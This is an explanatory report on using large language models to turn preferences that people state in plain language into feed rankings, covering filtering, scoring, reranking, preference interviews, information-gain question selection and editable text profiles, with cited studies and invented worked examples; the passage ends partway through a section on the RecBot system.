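# Ranking recommendations from preferences stated in plain language, using large language models

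## How recommenders rank, and where a person's words can enter

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks items from a large collection, such as posts, films, news articles or products, and ranks them for one person. Most recommenders record what a person clicks, likes, watches and buys, use that record to predict what the person will do next, and rank items by those predictions. People who dislike the results have mostly had to adjust them with buttons, such as "see less often", and lists of topics.

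Large language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary text, let people state their preferences more directly. In October 2026 Facebook began to let people say in their own words what they want to see more or less of in the main feed and in Reels, its short videos. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the company promised an immediate effect. A request, in this report, is anything a person writes to change their recommendations, whether for the moment or as a standing rule. To act on a request, a system has to translate the words into a new order of items in a way that fits the existing ranking system.

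### Retrieval, then ranking

A large platform has too many items to examine each one closely every time someone opens the app, so it selects recommendations in two stages. The first, retrieval, quickly and roughly cuts the catalogue down to a short list called the candidate set. In the second, ranking, a slower, more thorough model scores every candidate, and the system shows the highest scorers.

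Both stages are unusually easy to see at the social network X, which published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. According to X's documentation (2026), candidates come mainly from a store of recent posts by accounts the person follows and a search across everybody else's posts. The search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, or here a person's history, so that similar things lie close together. One network computes an embedding for the person, another computes one for each post, and the posts that best match the person become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts with words the person has muted. A model built on the language model Grok scores the rest. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's explanation of the code, reports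 that the system gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The 15 spare posts replace those that late safety checks remove.

The usual scoring rule is a weighted sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a paper on steering recommenders by written request, give it in this form:

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item. Each fₖ is one signal, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives it. Most signals predict how likely the user is to do a particular thing with the item, such as like it or reply to it. A few don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's content rules. The total is the item's base score, before the system considers any request. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the same sequence for Facebook's short videos, where the system makes predictions, then computes a relevance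 score, then orders the videos.

X's documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, and JOPR counts about sixty in the code. Each action's weight is multiplied by the probability that a person will take it. In JOPR's reading, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report about −234. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of reporting it (the percentages are invented). On these three signals, the post's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.0005, or 0.033. Without the risk of a report, it would be 0.15. Reports are so rare that a small weight would hardly change the score. Because the weight applies to a prediction about one person, a single actual report does not cancel 468 actual likes. JOPR makes this point to correct a claim that spread after X released the code.

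Platforms typically set these weights using A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to different groups of people. A platform may also adjust the sum afterward. X, for example, multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, so that one busy account does not fill the screen.

X's ranking model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so X can store the score and reuse it. A language model that sorts twenty posts in one prompt to fit a written request may judge the same post differently when the other posts change, so its judgments may not be reusable.

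### What people do and what they say

The weighted sum relies mostly on revealed preference, which is what a system infers a person wants from clicks, likes, viewing time and purchases. A stated preference is what the person says they want. The two can differ for ordinary reasons. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. Viewing time is also a poor guide to motive, because a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

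Click data also records only past choices, so it can't show when people want something they have never chosen. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who would like to see long, thoughtful history videos but has never watched one.

A recommender that uses stated preferences may still need behavioural data, because people put only a small part of what they want into words and the system has to infer the rest. A reader who asks for local news, for example, will not think to mention the football club they follow or the cooking videos they watch.

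Some older controls fall between behavior and stated preferences. A click on "not interested", for example, is a very short statement. Twitter, as X was then called, gave the predicted chance of such feedback a high weight in an earlier formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this but argued that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better. A click doesn't give the person's reason. They may be tired of the topic, dislike the author, or have already seen the story.

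### One request and five posts

Suppose a person writes: "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." The recommender has five posts to put in order, with these (invented) base scores:

| Post | Content | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Local crime report | 0.80 |
| B | New bus route | 0.35 |
| C | National political quarrel | 0.70 |
| D | Library reopening | 0.25 |
| E | Celebrity video | 0.60 |

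Ranking by behaviour alone gives the order A, C, E, B, D. The post the person has just refused comes first, and the two that fit the request come last. The recommender is working correctly, since many people who would rather not read about crime still click on a report from the next street.

The request contains two kinds of instruction. "No crime stories" reads as a hard constraint, which no shown item may break. "Calm news about my town" is a soft preference, which raises or lowers an item's score without excluding anything. Most people would expect B and D at the top and A removed. C and E are harder to place because neither is local, and the quarrel is plainly not calm, though the video might be calm.

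The words also leave the scope of the request unclear. Trattner points out that showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are three different requests, and that a story's source, subject and style are also separate. Posts A and B could easily come from the same local newspaper, so a system that mutes the newspaper to remove the crime report would misinterpret the request.

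### Four places where words can act

Filtering is the simplest method. X already drops posts that contain a muted keyword, and a filter for crime stories would remove A and leave C, E, B, D, with the political quarrel on top. A filter can only remove posts, so "calm" and "my town" have no effect. Keyword filters also make mistakes. Muting "crime" lets through "Two arrested after Mill Street break-in" and might remove post D if it mentions that a crime novelist will reopen the library. A language model that judges whether a post is a crime story can avoid both mistakes.

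Words can also enter the score. Carroll and colleagues add one term to the sum:

score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here r is the request, and v is the request score, which measures how well the item fits the request and can come from a language model. The weight w_control sets how much the words count against everything else. In the example, B overtakes C only if w_control times the difference between their request scores is more than 0.35, and D needs more than 0.45. If the weight is small, a platform can truthfully say that it took the request into account even though the order stayed the same. Facebook's control broadly works this way, since Meta combines what people write with its existing signals. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta also gives newly added interests extra weight for a limited period. Hard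 constraints fit badly into a sum, because an item with a high enough base score can still rank high after any fixed penalty. "No crime stories" should therefore be a filter, even when the rest of the request goes into the score.

Reranking comes later, once the candidate set is finished. A language model receives the candidates along with the request and puts them in a new order, perhaps B, D, E, C with A left out. A developer can add this step to an existing recommender without rebuilding it, but the model can only reorder or drop the items that retrieval delivered. If retrieval had kept only the three posts with the highest base scores, the reranker would have received A, C and E. After it dropped A, the person who asked for calm town news would have been left with a political quarrel and a celebrity video.

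A request can also enter at retrieval, where it can change which items come up at all. Carroll and colleagues regard this as essential, but retrieval is also where using a language model takes the most computation. There may be billions of items to search, and a system that runs the model on each of m items needs m calls for every new request. Their solution is to compute a single embedding of the request and compare it with item embeddings prepared in advance, much as X matches people to posts.

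### A profile in plain language

Each of these arrangements uses the request alongside a hidden record of behaviour. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed replacing that record with a short text in ordinary language that represents the person, and recommending from that text alone. They call such a text "scrutable", meaning short and clear enough for the person to review and edit directly. It is one form of profile, a stored record of preferences that the person can read and change.

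The proposal splits the work into two tasks. The first is to write a summary of a person's preferences, within a fixed length, from their ratings, reviews or viewing history and descriptions of the items. The second is to rank a set of candidate items using only that summary. The length limit involves a trade-off, since a longer summary can hold more of what a person likes but takes more effort to check. The quality of the summary also limits how good the recommendations can be.

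An illustration in the paper shows how editing a written description of someone's tastes could change their recommendations. From nine film ratings, the system writes that the person likes science fiction and films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. Its suggestions include *The Green Mile* and *The Waterboy*. The person then corrects the text to say that they like more refined romantic comedies but dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics, a distinction the system could not have drawn from the nine ratings. The original mistake may have come from their low rating of *The Hangover*. After the correction, the suggestions include *Roman Holiday* and *Arrival*.

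Radlinski and colleagues also say that people whose tastes have shifted could edit the summary at once, without waiting for new behaviour to outweigh the old, and that newcomers could write their own or bring one from another service. They were arguing for a line of research, which they supported with a qualitative feasibility study. They leave open the problem of writing a summary that is correct, easy to read and good enough to recommend from nearly as well as the best systems do.

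For the five posts, the proposal removes the base scores entirely. If the profile contains only "Calm news about my town. No crime stories.", it gives little basis for deciding whether C or E should come third. The football club and the cooking videos count only if the profile mentions them. Behaviour can still be used to write the first draft of the profile, but it affects the ranking only through sentences that the person can see and delete.

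Requests and profiles resemble search queries, and the techniques for handling them overlap. But a search query usually serves one need at one moment, and a long query mostly lists conditions that a result must meet all at once. A profile has to cover the range of someone's interests, and no single item will match all of them. A person who likes both jazz and gardening, for example, doesn't expect each item to involve both. A request can also stay in force long after the person wrote it, as "never show me war films" does. The systems discussed here differ from recommendation by chat because they change the person's feed. A chatbot that suggests five films does so within the conversation and leaves the feed unchanged.

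### Stability, efficiency and faithfulness

Wherever the words enter, the translation from words to ranking must pass three tests. One is stability, which means that the ranking stays the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a language model should return the same ranking whether it receives the five posts in the order A to E or E to A.

Scoring posts with a language model takes time and money. Five posts need at most five calls. At one call per candidate, a service with a thousand candidates per request and a million requests a day would need a billion calls a day, and each person would expect the feed to change while they watched.

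Faithfulness means that the ranking changes as the person asked, and for no other reason. If A disappears and B and D rise to the top, the ranking has changed as asked. If B also beats D only because the bus company wrote a longer post, the post's length has affected the ranking, which the person never asked for. Trattner would also have auditors check over time whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" lowers a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline.

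A system can do well on two of these tests and still be useless. For example, one that ignores every request and keeps returning A, C, E, B, D is perfectly stable and adds no cost.

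## Helping people say what they want

Language models can follow a long, detailed description of a feed, but people rarely write one. For example, the request "Calm news about my town. No crime stories." leaves it unclear whether the writer would want to see a political quarrel or a celebrity video. The writer could probably have settled both in a few seconds if asked.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap and explain it with two findings from psychology. People believe they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and they plan as if everything will go well. Someone who asks for "funny posts" pictures the good ones and doesn't think to exclude advertisements. Existing platforms have also taught people to think of feeds in terms of topics and keywords, so people leave out tone, purpose and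 whatever would spoil the feed for them.

Participants in the study often left basic information out of their requests. One wanted news about "my community" but didn't say where that was. Another asked for scores and trade rumors and got mostly soccer, but had wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. A fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners named both teams but forgot to ask for only factual updates.

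People also misdescribe their own preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people for rules about valid email addresses. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, had people rank features of news articles by importance, and found that these rankings poorly predicted which articles the same people chose. So an interface has to help people correct what they said as well as add to it.

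### Five ways to ask

The methods differ in how much work they leave to the person. Applied to the request for calm town news, they might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Method | What the person sees | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank box | "What would you like to see?" | Quick, and the person decides what to mention |
| Written guidance | The same box, with a reminder to cover purpose, topics, tone and things to avoid | Costs almost nothing to add |
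| Interview by a model | "Does 'my town' include the villages around it?" | Follows up on what this person wrote |
| Calculated question | "Would you rather see a calm story from elsewhere or a heated one from your town?" | Learns as much as possible from each answer |
| Example items | The library reopening and the political quarrel, each with "more" and "less" buttons | Needs no words |

A blank text box suits someone with one clear wish. Even a short answer is informative, because people tend to write down what they care about most. Guidance and interviews remind people of things they forgot. An interviewer can also save them effort by suggesting answers. Popowski and colleagues saw participants echo the model's suggestions or paste them in whole. However, those suggestions influence the result. People partly form their preferences during the conversation, so an interface should let them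 change earlier answers.

Calculated questions and example items require very little typing, but the person can respond only to what the system presents.

### An interview about a feed

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer on OpenAI's GPT-5 and tested it against both a blank box and written guidance. The interview starts from a short description that the person has already written and goes through three stages:

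- **Purpose.** What should a post do for the person, and how do they want to feel when they read it? Someone who follows medical research might want alerts about new studies, or practical tips.
- **Topic.** Which neighboring subjects belong in the feed, and which would distract or upset? A person who asked for food posts might have to decide about kitchen gadgets and restaurant gossip.
- **Quality.** What should the posts be like? The questions here concern such things as fact against opinion, difficulty, and how sharp the jokes may be.

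The model asks one question at a time, and each should need only a sentence or two in reply. It is instructed to aim for two or three questions per stage, to suggest only kinds of post that are common on the network, and to make clear that having no preference is fine. After each answer, the person marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. A separate prompt then checks whether the stage has met its goals.

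At the end, the person can add or correct anything, and the model writes up the conversation as a graded description of which posts are best (scores of 0.8 to 1.0), which are acceptable, which to penalize and which to score at zero. In one case, two sentences asking for unbiased, well-sourced news became a full page favoring source links, calm wording and relevance to the United States.

The experiment had 400 participants in the United States. Everyone first described a feed in a blank box. Half then took the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with guidance that listed the same considerations. For each description, the system built a feed from a fixed set of 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using one prompt to discard irrelevant posts and another to rate the rest. Participants saw their two feeds side by side, in random order, rated the top twenty posts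 in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| Preference | Interview group | Written-guidance group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neutral | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the blank-box feed | 29% | 28% |

(The published figures for the guidance group add up to 98%.) The interview group's preference for the new feed was statistically significant, but the guidance group's was not. The difference between the groups was modest but statistically significant. People in the interview group liked 56% of the posts in the new feed, up from 50% in the blank-box feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. Guidance produced no detectable change in these ratings.

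The guidance covered much the same topics as the interviewer's questions, but it hardly helped. Many participants changed little in their second description, and some couldn't tell the two feeds apart. People given a checklist still seem to have to do the hard part themselves, which is working out what "tone" or "things to avoid" means for their feed.

Results from the guidance group also rule out the explanation that any second attempt beats the first. But some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's rewriting of the interviews. It turned each interview into a graded scale, whereas the manual descriptions appear to have reached the ranking model as people wrote them. Putting another group's written answers through the same rewriting would show how much it contributed. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview, and they judged it only once.

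Interviewed people became harder to please. They rated the posts in their blank-box feeds lower than the guidance group rated theirs, perhaps because the questions had made them think about what they wanted. Li and colleagues looked for a similar shift in their own experiments and found none, but their participants gave yes-or-no judgments, which may hide a small drop in enthusiasm. A developer who compares average satisfaction between interviewed and uninterviewed users could therefore underestimate how much the interview helps. Having each person rate both feeds avoids most of this problem.

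The interview took longer than writing with guidance, but participants did not find it more tiring. On a standard workload questionnaire with scales from 0 to 20, the two groups reported similar mental demand and effort. The interview group felt less time pressure (2.8 against 3.9) and slightly less frustration (3.4 against 4.0), and felt more successful (17.1 against 15.1). Their main complaint was that the model took too long to reply. Participants in the guidance group more often had trouble getting started. One said, "I didn't know what to write at first."

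### When more detail makes the feed worse

Nearly three in ten of the people interviewed preferred the feed based on their own unaided description to the one based on their interview. Some found the interview feed repetitive and the other feed broader or better balanced. Others said the interview feed strayed off topic, which is surprising because it was based on a much more detailed description.

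A small supply of posts can explain both complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 20,000 posts, or 200, are about *Star Wars*. The interview adds four conditions on tone, length and so on, and each rules out half of the remaining posts. That leaves twelve or thirteen posts for a feed that shows twenty. These posts are much alike, and the rest of the feed is filled with posts that have the right tone and length but a different subject. One participant who had asked for *Star Wars* in both descriptions found more of it in the blank-box feed.

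Extra detail can also obscure what matters most. Popowski and colleagues describe a participant in an earlier study of 102 people who asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn. The interview turned this into 170 words about fashion, including the inner workings of high-fashion ateliers. The participant preferred the blank-box feed because it was more positive, and the short description behind it had put positivity first because it contained little else.

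In that earlier study, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% the blank-box feed, even though people liked 67% of the posts in the interview feed and 60% in the blank-box feed. Ratings of individual posts can miss problems with the feed as a whole. For example, people may rate each of twenty posts on the same theme highly but still find the feed dull.

The researchers then added the importance ratings, told the interviewer to avoid niche suggestions, and had it propose ways to broaden requests that were too narrow. The later study's result, 48% against 29%, is much better, but several things changed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Three levels of importance are also crude. A person may insist on a factual tone for injury reports and not care about it anywhere else.

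Even so, a developer can use the ratings to turn essential preferences into hard constraints, while mild ones should stay soft. The system can also check how many posts match as the interview proceeds. If a new condition would leave only a dozen, the system can tell the person and offer to relax the condition. Popowski and colleagues recommend such feedback, which their interviewer could not give because it had no access to the available posts.

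### Choosing the next question

The feed interviewer chooses its questions based on a prompt that tells it what to find out. Li and colleagues introduced this general approach in 2023 and called it generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave GPT-4 a task description and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative that was easy to answer. In one version, the model invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. In another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in the third, open-ended ones.

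Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes describing which articles they would read, which email addresses a program should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer and how quickly that probability rose, so a method scored higher if it produced the same increase sooner.

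GATE beat a paragraph written by the user in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, though the bread result was not significant. For article recommendation, open-ended questions did significantly better than having people label articles from a ready-made pool. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so. For email addresses, the model did slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though this may be noise.

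A prompted model keeps no explicit record of which preferences are still uncertain, and it can repeat questions. In the later experiments by Handa and colleagues, one participant complained that the chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way. Their own system, OPEN, chooses questions by calculation. A language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science. A statistical model keeps a range of plausible weights for each feature and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. The language model puts that question into words, and the statistical model updates the weights after the answer.

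Expected information gain is the amount by which a question should reduce uncertainty about the person, averaged over the possible answers. The unit is the bit, and the measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. A yes-or-no answer that could equally go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0. The gain from a question q is

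EIG(q) = H(answer) − average H(answer, if we knew what the person wants)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain even with full knowledge of the person's preference. Subtracting the second term removes the uncertainty that comes from vague questions and careless replies.

Suppose the system has two hypotheses about the person who wants calm town news and considers them equally likely. Either calm is what matters, and quiet stories from elsewhere are welcome, or only local stories will do. It has three questions to choose from (all the percentages are invented):

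| Question | "Yes" if calm matters | "Yes" if only local | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like a calm story from elsewhere? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Do you like interesting posts? | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Do you read more in the morning than at night? | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For the question about calm stories, the overall chance of a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. Under either hypothesis the answer is 90% predictable, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits and a gain of 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The answer to the question about reading times is equally unpredictable overall, but it stays just as unpredictable under either hypothesis, so the gain is zero. A system that asked whichever question it was least able to predict the answer to would rate the two equally.

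Each of OPEN's questions asks people to choose between two options, and each option combines two of the ten features, so there are 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs. Handa and colleagues assigned about 40 people to each version of the system, let them answer questions for five minutes, and then tested predictions on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. When the same statistical model made the predictions, choosing the pairs by calculation worked better than having a language model choose them. The wording also mattered, since results were much worse when people had to interpret the bare list of features themselves.

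When a language model made the predictions instead, open-ended questions did far better than both kinds of paired question, although OPEN's combination of questions and predictions still performed best overall. The success of open-ended questions makes sense because a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, while a sentence can give many and may include something missing from the list of ten features.

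Instead of using a fixed list, *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write many possible descriptions of the target. It discards any that conflict with earlier answers, then uses the remaining descriptions to calculate the information gain of each candidate question. The researchers found the discarding step necessary because even GPT-4o often proposed descriptions that contradicted earlier answers. In the guessing game 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions.

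Choudhury and colleagues also report better film recommendations, but they used a language model to play the person with the preferences, so their test doesn't show whether real people would get bored with the questions. The information gain calculation also assumes a fixed right answer, as in Twenty Questions. If people settle some of their preferences only when a question brings them up, as the feed interviews suggest, the system's questions help create some of the preferences it measures. Information gain can still rule out redundant questions, but it is a weaker guide to which subjects to raise.

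### Descriptions against rated examples

People who can't describe what they want may still recognize it. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) compared words and examples by asking 37 people without programming experience to build personal filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove" to create a test set for their filters. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. One tool learned from labeled examples, one applied keyword rules, and one passed written instructions to GPT-4.

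Written instructions gave the highest F1 score, 0.14 above labeled examples and 0.11 above rules. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter catches) with precision (the share of removed comments that were unwanted). The advantage came from recall, which was more than 0.2 higher than with either alternative.

Accuracy, the share of all comments handled correctly, hardly differed. The average test set had 35 unwanted comments, so the gain in recall over keyword rules means the filter caught about eight more of them. Since accuracy was about the same, the filter must also have removed about eight more acceptable comments (a rough calculation from averages). That is an improvement if a person minds an insult getting through more than a friendly comment disappearing, and an interface could let users say which they mind more.

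Instructions also improved quickly and then stopped improving. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes. After that, they struggled to explain finer distinctions, such as the difference between calling someone a fool and seriously attacking them. One participant's filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and the participant could only guess why. Many ended up pasting examples into their instructions or listing forbidden words.

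Participants had no clear overall favorite among the three tools, and which one they found easiest depended on the kind of preference they had. Labeling suited people with strong reactions but no clear principle, and participants rated it less demanding and less frustrating than the other two. Instructions suited people with a clear, general idea, such as no calls for violence. Keywords worked best for avoiding a specific event.

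Labeling also has limitations. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another worried that if all the rejected comments happened to mention Texas, the filter would learn to remove any comment that mentions Texas. A one-sentence written instruction would prevent either problem, which is a good reason to combine labeling with written instructions.

*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) combines written descriptions with labels to filter comments. A person writes a short description, and the system asks for labels only on comments that the language model classifies inconsistently, where the description is most likely to be ambiguous. When the filter later makes mistakes, the system groups them into patterns and proposes edits in plain language, which the person can accept or change. In a lab study, all 16 participants preferred this way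 of revising a filter to a fully automatic method that performed about equally well. Ten YouTube creators then used the system for three weeks, and six kept using it or said they would like to. Neither study compared it with a plain text box, so the evidence favors keeping people involved in revisions more than it favors any particular mix of words and labels.

People can also refine their preferences gradually by responding to examples. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts the user when it can't determine whether a video fits a stated preference. Someone who asked for scientific fun facts might reach a clip about human culture and see a small prompt asking whether they want more like it. If they answer yes, the extension broadens the written preference. It also suggests new preferences based on behavior. If someone watches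 several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest a rule to avoid them.

In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those using Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the comparison group, who had to take the initiative. Both groups rated their version about equally easy to use. Feeds in the Compass group also contained more of what people wanted (49.3% against 20.3%), but Barua and colleagues attribute this largely to another feature, which steered YouTube automatically by imitating the viewing habits of someone with those preferences. The trial is small, but the difference in refinements is large enough to suggest that people will answer questions inside a feed that they would rarely go to a settings page to answer.

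### When to stop asking

A simple limit on the number of questions is easy to build. The feed interviewer's target totals six to nine questions over the three main stages. Popowski and colleagues found that their earlier version kept pushing people toward more specific feeds because it had no principled rule for stopping. In the later version, the model moves on when its questions become repetitive or too specific, or when the person repeatedly expresses no preference.

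A system that calculates information gain can stop asking questions when the expected gain becomes small. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ends a survey once the expected gain from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first. On a survey of social values, it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and achieved 94% of the improvement in predictions that a person's full set of answers would have given. The system had learned from thousands of earlier respondents how answers to one question predict answers to others. A service that takes free-form requests may have no comparable data when it starts.

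In the example of calm town news, the system assigns a 90% probability to calm mattering most after a "yes" to the first question. A second question of the same quality would then add 0.21 bits, or 40% of the first question's gain. With the threshold set at half of the first question's gain, the system would stop asking.

A question can provide information without being useful. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that AI agents in general should ask a question only if the expected improvement in their decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison between asking and acting, and tests it against a rule that keeps asking until uncertainty has fallen by a fixed percentage.

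Suppose a system must decide whether to show a calm story from elsewhere. Showing it is worth +1 if the person welcomes it and −1 if they don't, and leaving it out is worth 0. If the hypotheses are equally likely, showing the story has an expected value of 0. If the system asks first, the answer is "yes" half the time. The person then has a 0.9 chance of welcoming the story, so showing it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Otherwise the system leaves the story out. Asking first therefore has an average value of 0.4, and the question is worth asking if the inconvenience to the person is less than 0.4 on the same scale.

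After the "yes", showing the story has an expected value of 0.8. A second "yes" would only confirm that choice, and a "no" would make the hypotheses equally likely again, so that showing the story and leaving it out would be worth the same. The expected value after a second question is therefore still 0.8. Because the question would provide 0.21 bits of information without improving the decision, any drawback, even a moment's irritation, is a reason to stop asking.

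A feed involves many such decisions at once, but a developer can approximate the test by having the system rank the candidates under each likely answer and compare the results. If the top of the feed stays the same, the system can skip the question. A standing rule justifies more questions than a passing mood because it will affect many more feeds. Hard constraints need particular care, since people can't object to posts they never see. Before permanently applying "No crime stories", the system might ask whether the rule covers a warning about a scam on the person's own street.

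## Keeping a record of preferences that people can read and edit

A request can affect tomorrow's feed only if the system keeps a record of it. The record can be free text, such as a paragraph about what the person likes. It can also be structured, with a separate entry for each preference and fields that a program can check.

A free-text record can hold almost any preference, including exceptions and reasons. However, a language model has to interpret the text every time the system ranks something, and two sentences can contradict each other without anyone noticing. A structured record lets a program compare "under $50" with a price, and lets the person delete one preference without changing the rest. But it loses any preference that has no field, such as "calm", because few catalogues label their items that way.

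### Profiles written by a model

Few people will write a profile from scratch, but a language model can draft one from their reviews or history. Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, tested whether such a draft is good enough to base recommendations on. For each person, they picked out the most important features in the reviews, such as a hotel's pool, based on how often each came up and how strongly it was associated with high or low ratings. They gave a small language model five reviews for each of the top five features, and it wrote a profile of at most 200 tokens (about 150 words). They then trained a second model, GPT-2, to predict the person's star rating of a film or hotel using only the profile and the item's title.

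The table shows how far the predictions were from the real ratings on average, in stars:

| Method | Films and TV | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Ratings by similar people | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Text profile | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Matrix factorization is a standard method that represents each person as a list of numbers learned from everybody's ratings. The text profile was about as accurate and, unlike that list, people can read it. On a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily, matrix factorization did slightly better for both films and hotels. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so a current model might do better. The test covered only items that people had chosen to review, so it didn't measure how well either method picks ten films from a whole catalogue.

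Five master's students also judged a sample of the profiles and found about nine in ten relevant to the reviews but only about three-quarters concise. The students didn't know the profiles' owners, so they couldn't tell whether the owners would have recognized themselves. The models sometimes added actors and characters who weren't in the reviews, which can introduce errors. Because the profiles are readable, their owners can at least find and delete an actor wrongly listed as a favorite.

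In *Enabling User Agency in Scalable Content Recommendations with Large Language Models*, a paper from Amazon, Li, Van den Burg and colleagues (2026) record a person's preferences as a list of short phrases instead of a paragraph. Each phrase, such as "indie folk music with acoustic arrangements", has a weight. A language model proposes interests that could explain each item in the person's history, and the system groups similar proposals into one interest. The model then revises the list up to ten times, using examples that the current version ranked well or badly. The system keeps the version that best predicts the person's clicks.

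On news data, these profiles ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the strongest competing system and 68% for a conventional neural recommender. For books, the figures were 70%, 67% and 60%. The other systems were trained on data from tens of thousands of people, while each profile used only its owner's history. All figures are averages over five runs of 300 people each.

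Readable as they are, these profiles are still revealed preferences put into words. The person who asked for calm town news keeps clicking on crime reports, so their list would probably include "local crime". They can delete the phrase, but that doesn't exclude the topic. Suppose the list has two equally weighted interests, "local crime" and "town news", and each post's score is its average similarity to them (the numbers are invented):

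| Post | Similarity to "local crime" | Similarity to "town news" | Score before deletion | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, local crime report | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| D, library reopening | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Deleting "local crime" puts D first, but A stays close behind because a crime in town is also town news. In the Amazon tests, 15% of people still received recommendations on a topic after it was removed from their profile. A later revision could also restore the phrase if the person kept clicking on crime stories, unless the system recorded that they had deleted it on purpose.

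The Amazon profiles have no way to record a dislike. The profiles that Ramos and colleagues tested could include dislikes but rarely did, because the average rating was four stars out of five. As a result, the model had few examples of how a dislike should affect its recommendations. Adding a like to a profile brought more matching items into the top ten for every feature tested, but adding a dislike was difficult.

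Reviews and titles also miss much of what people like about clothes or music. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had models describe product photos, song recordings and film trailers, then combined the descriptions of each person's items into an editable profile. The models never received titles or artists' names, so they couldn't simply repeat what they had learned about a famous song. A person could also upload songs new to the service. The researchers report accuracy competitive with that of standard recommenders.

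### From a command to a new ranking

A profile that records only likes would miss most of what people type into a feed. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 57% of commands on Alibaba's shopping platform were negative. The paper's system, RecBot, keeps a structured record of both likes and dislikes. People type comments on the products they see, and RecBot changes the next batch in response.

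The first part of RecBot, the parser, is a language model that receives the command, the current products and the existing record. It sorts each preference into one of four groups (the last example is invented):

| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Films released before 2020 | Romantic films |
| Unwanted | Luxury products above $500 | Anything too flashy |

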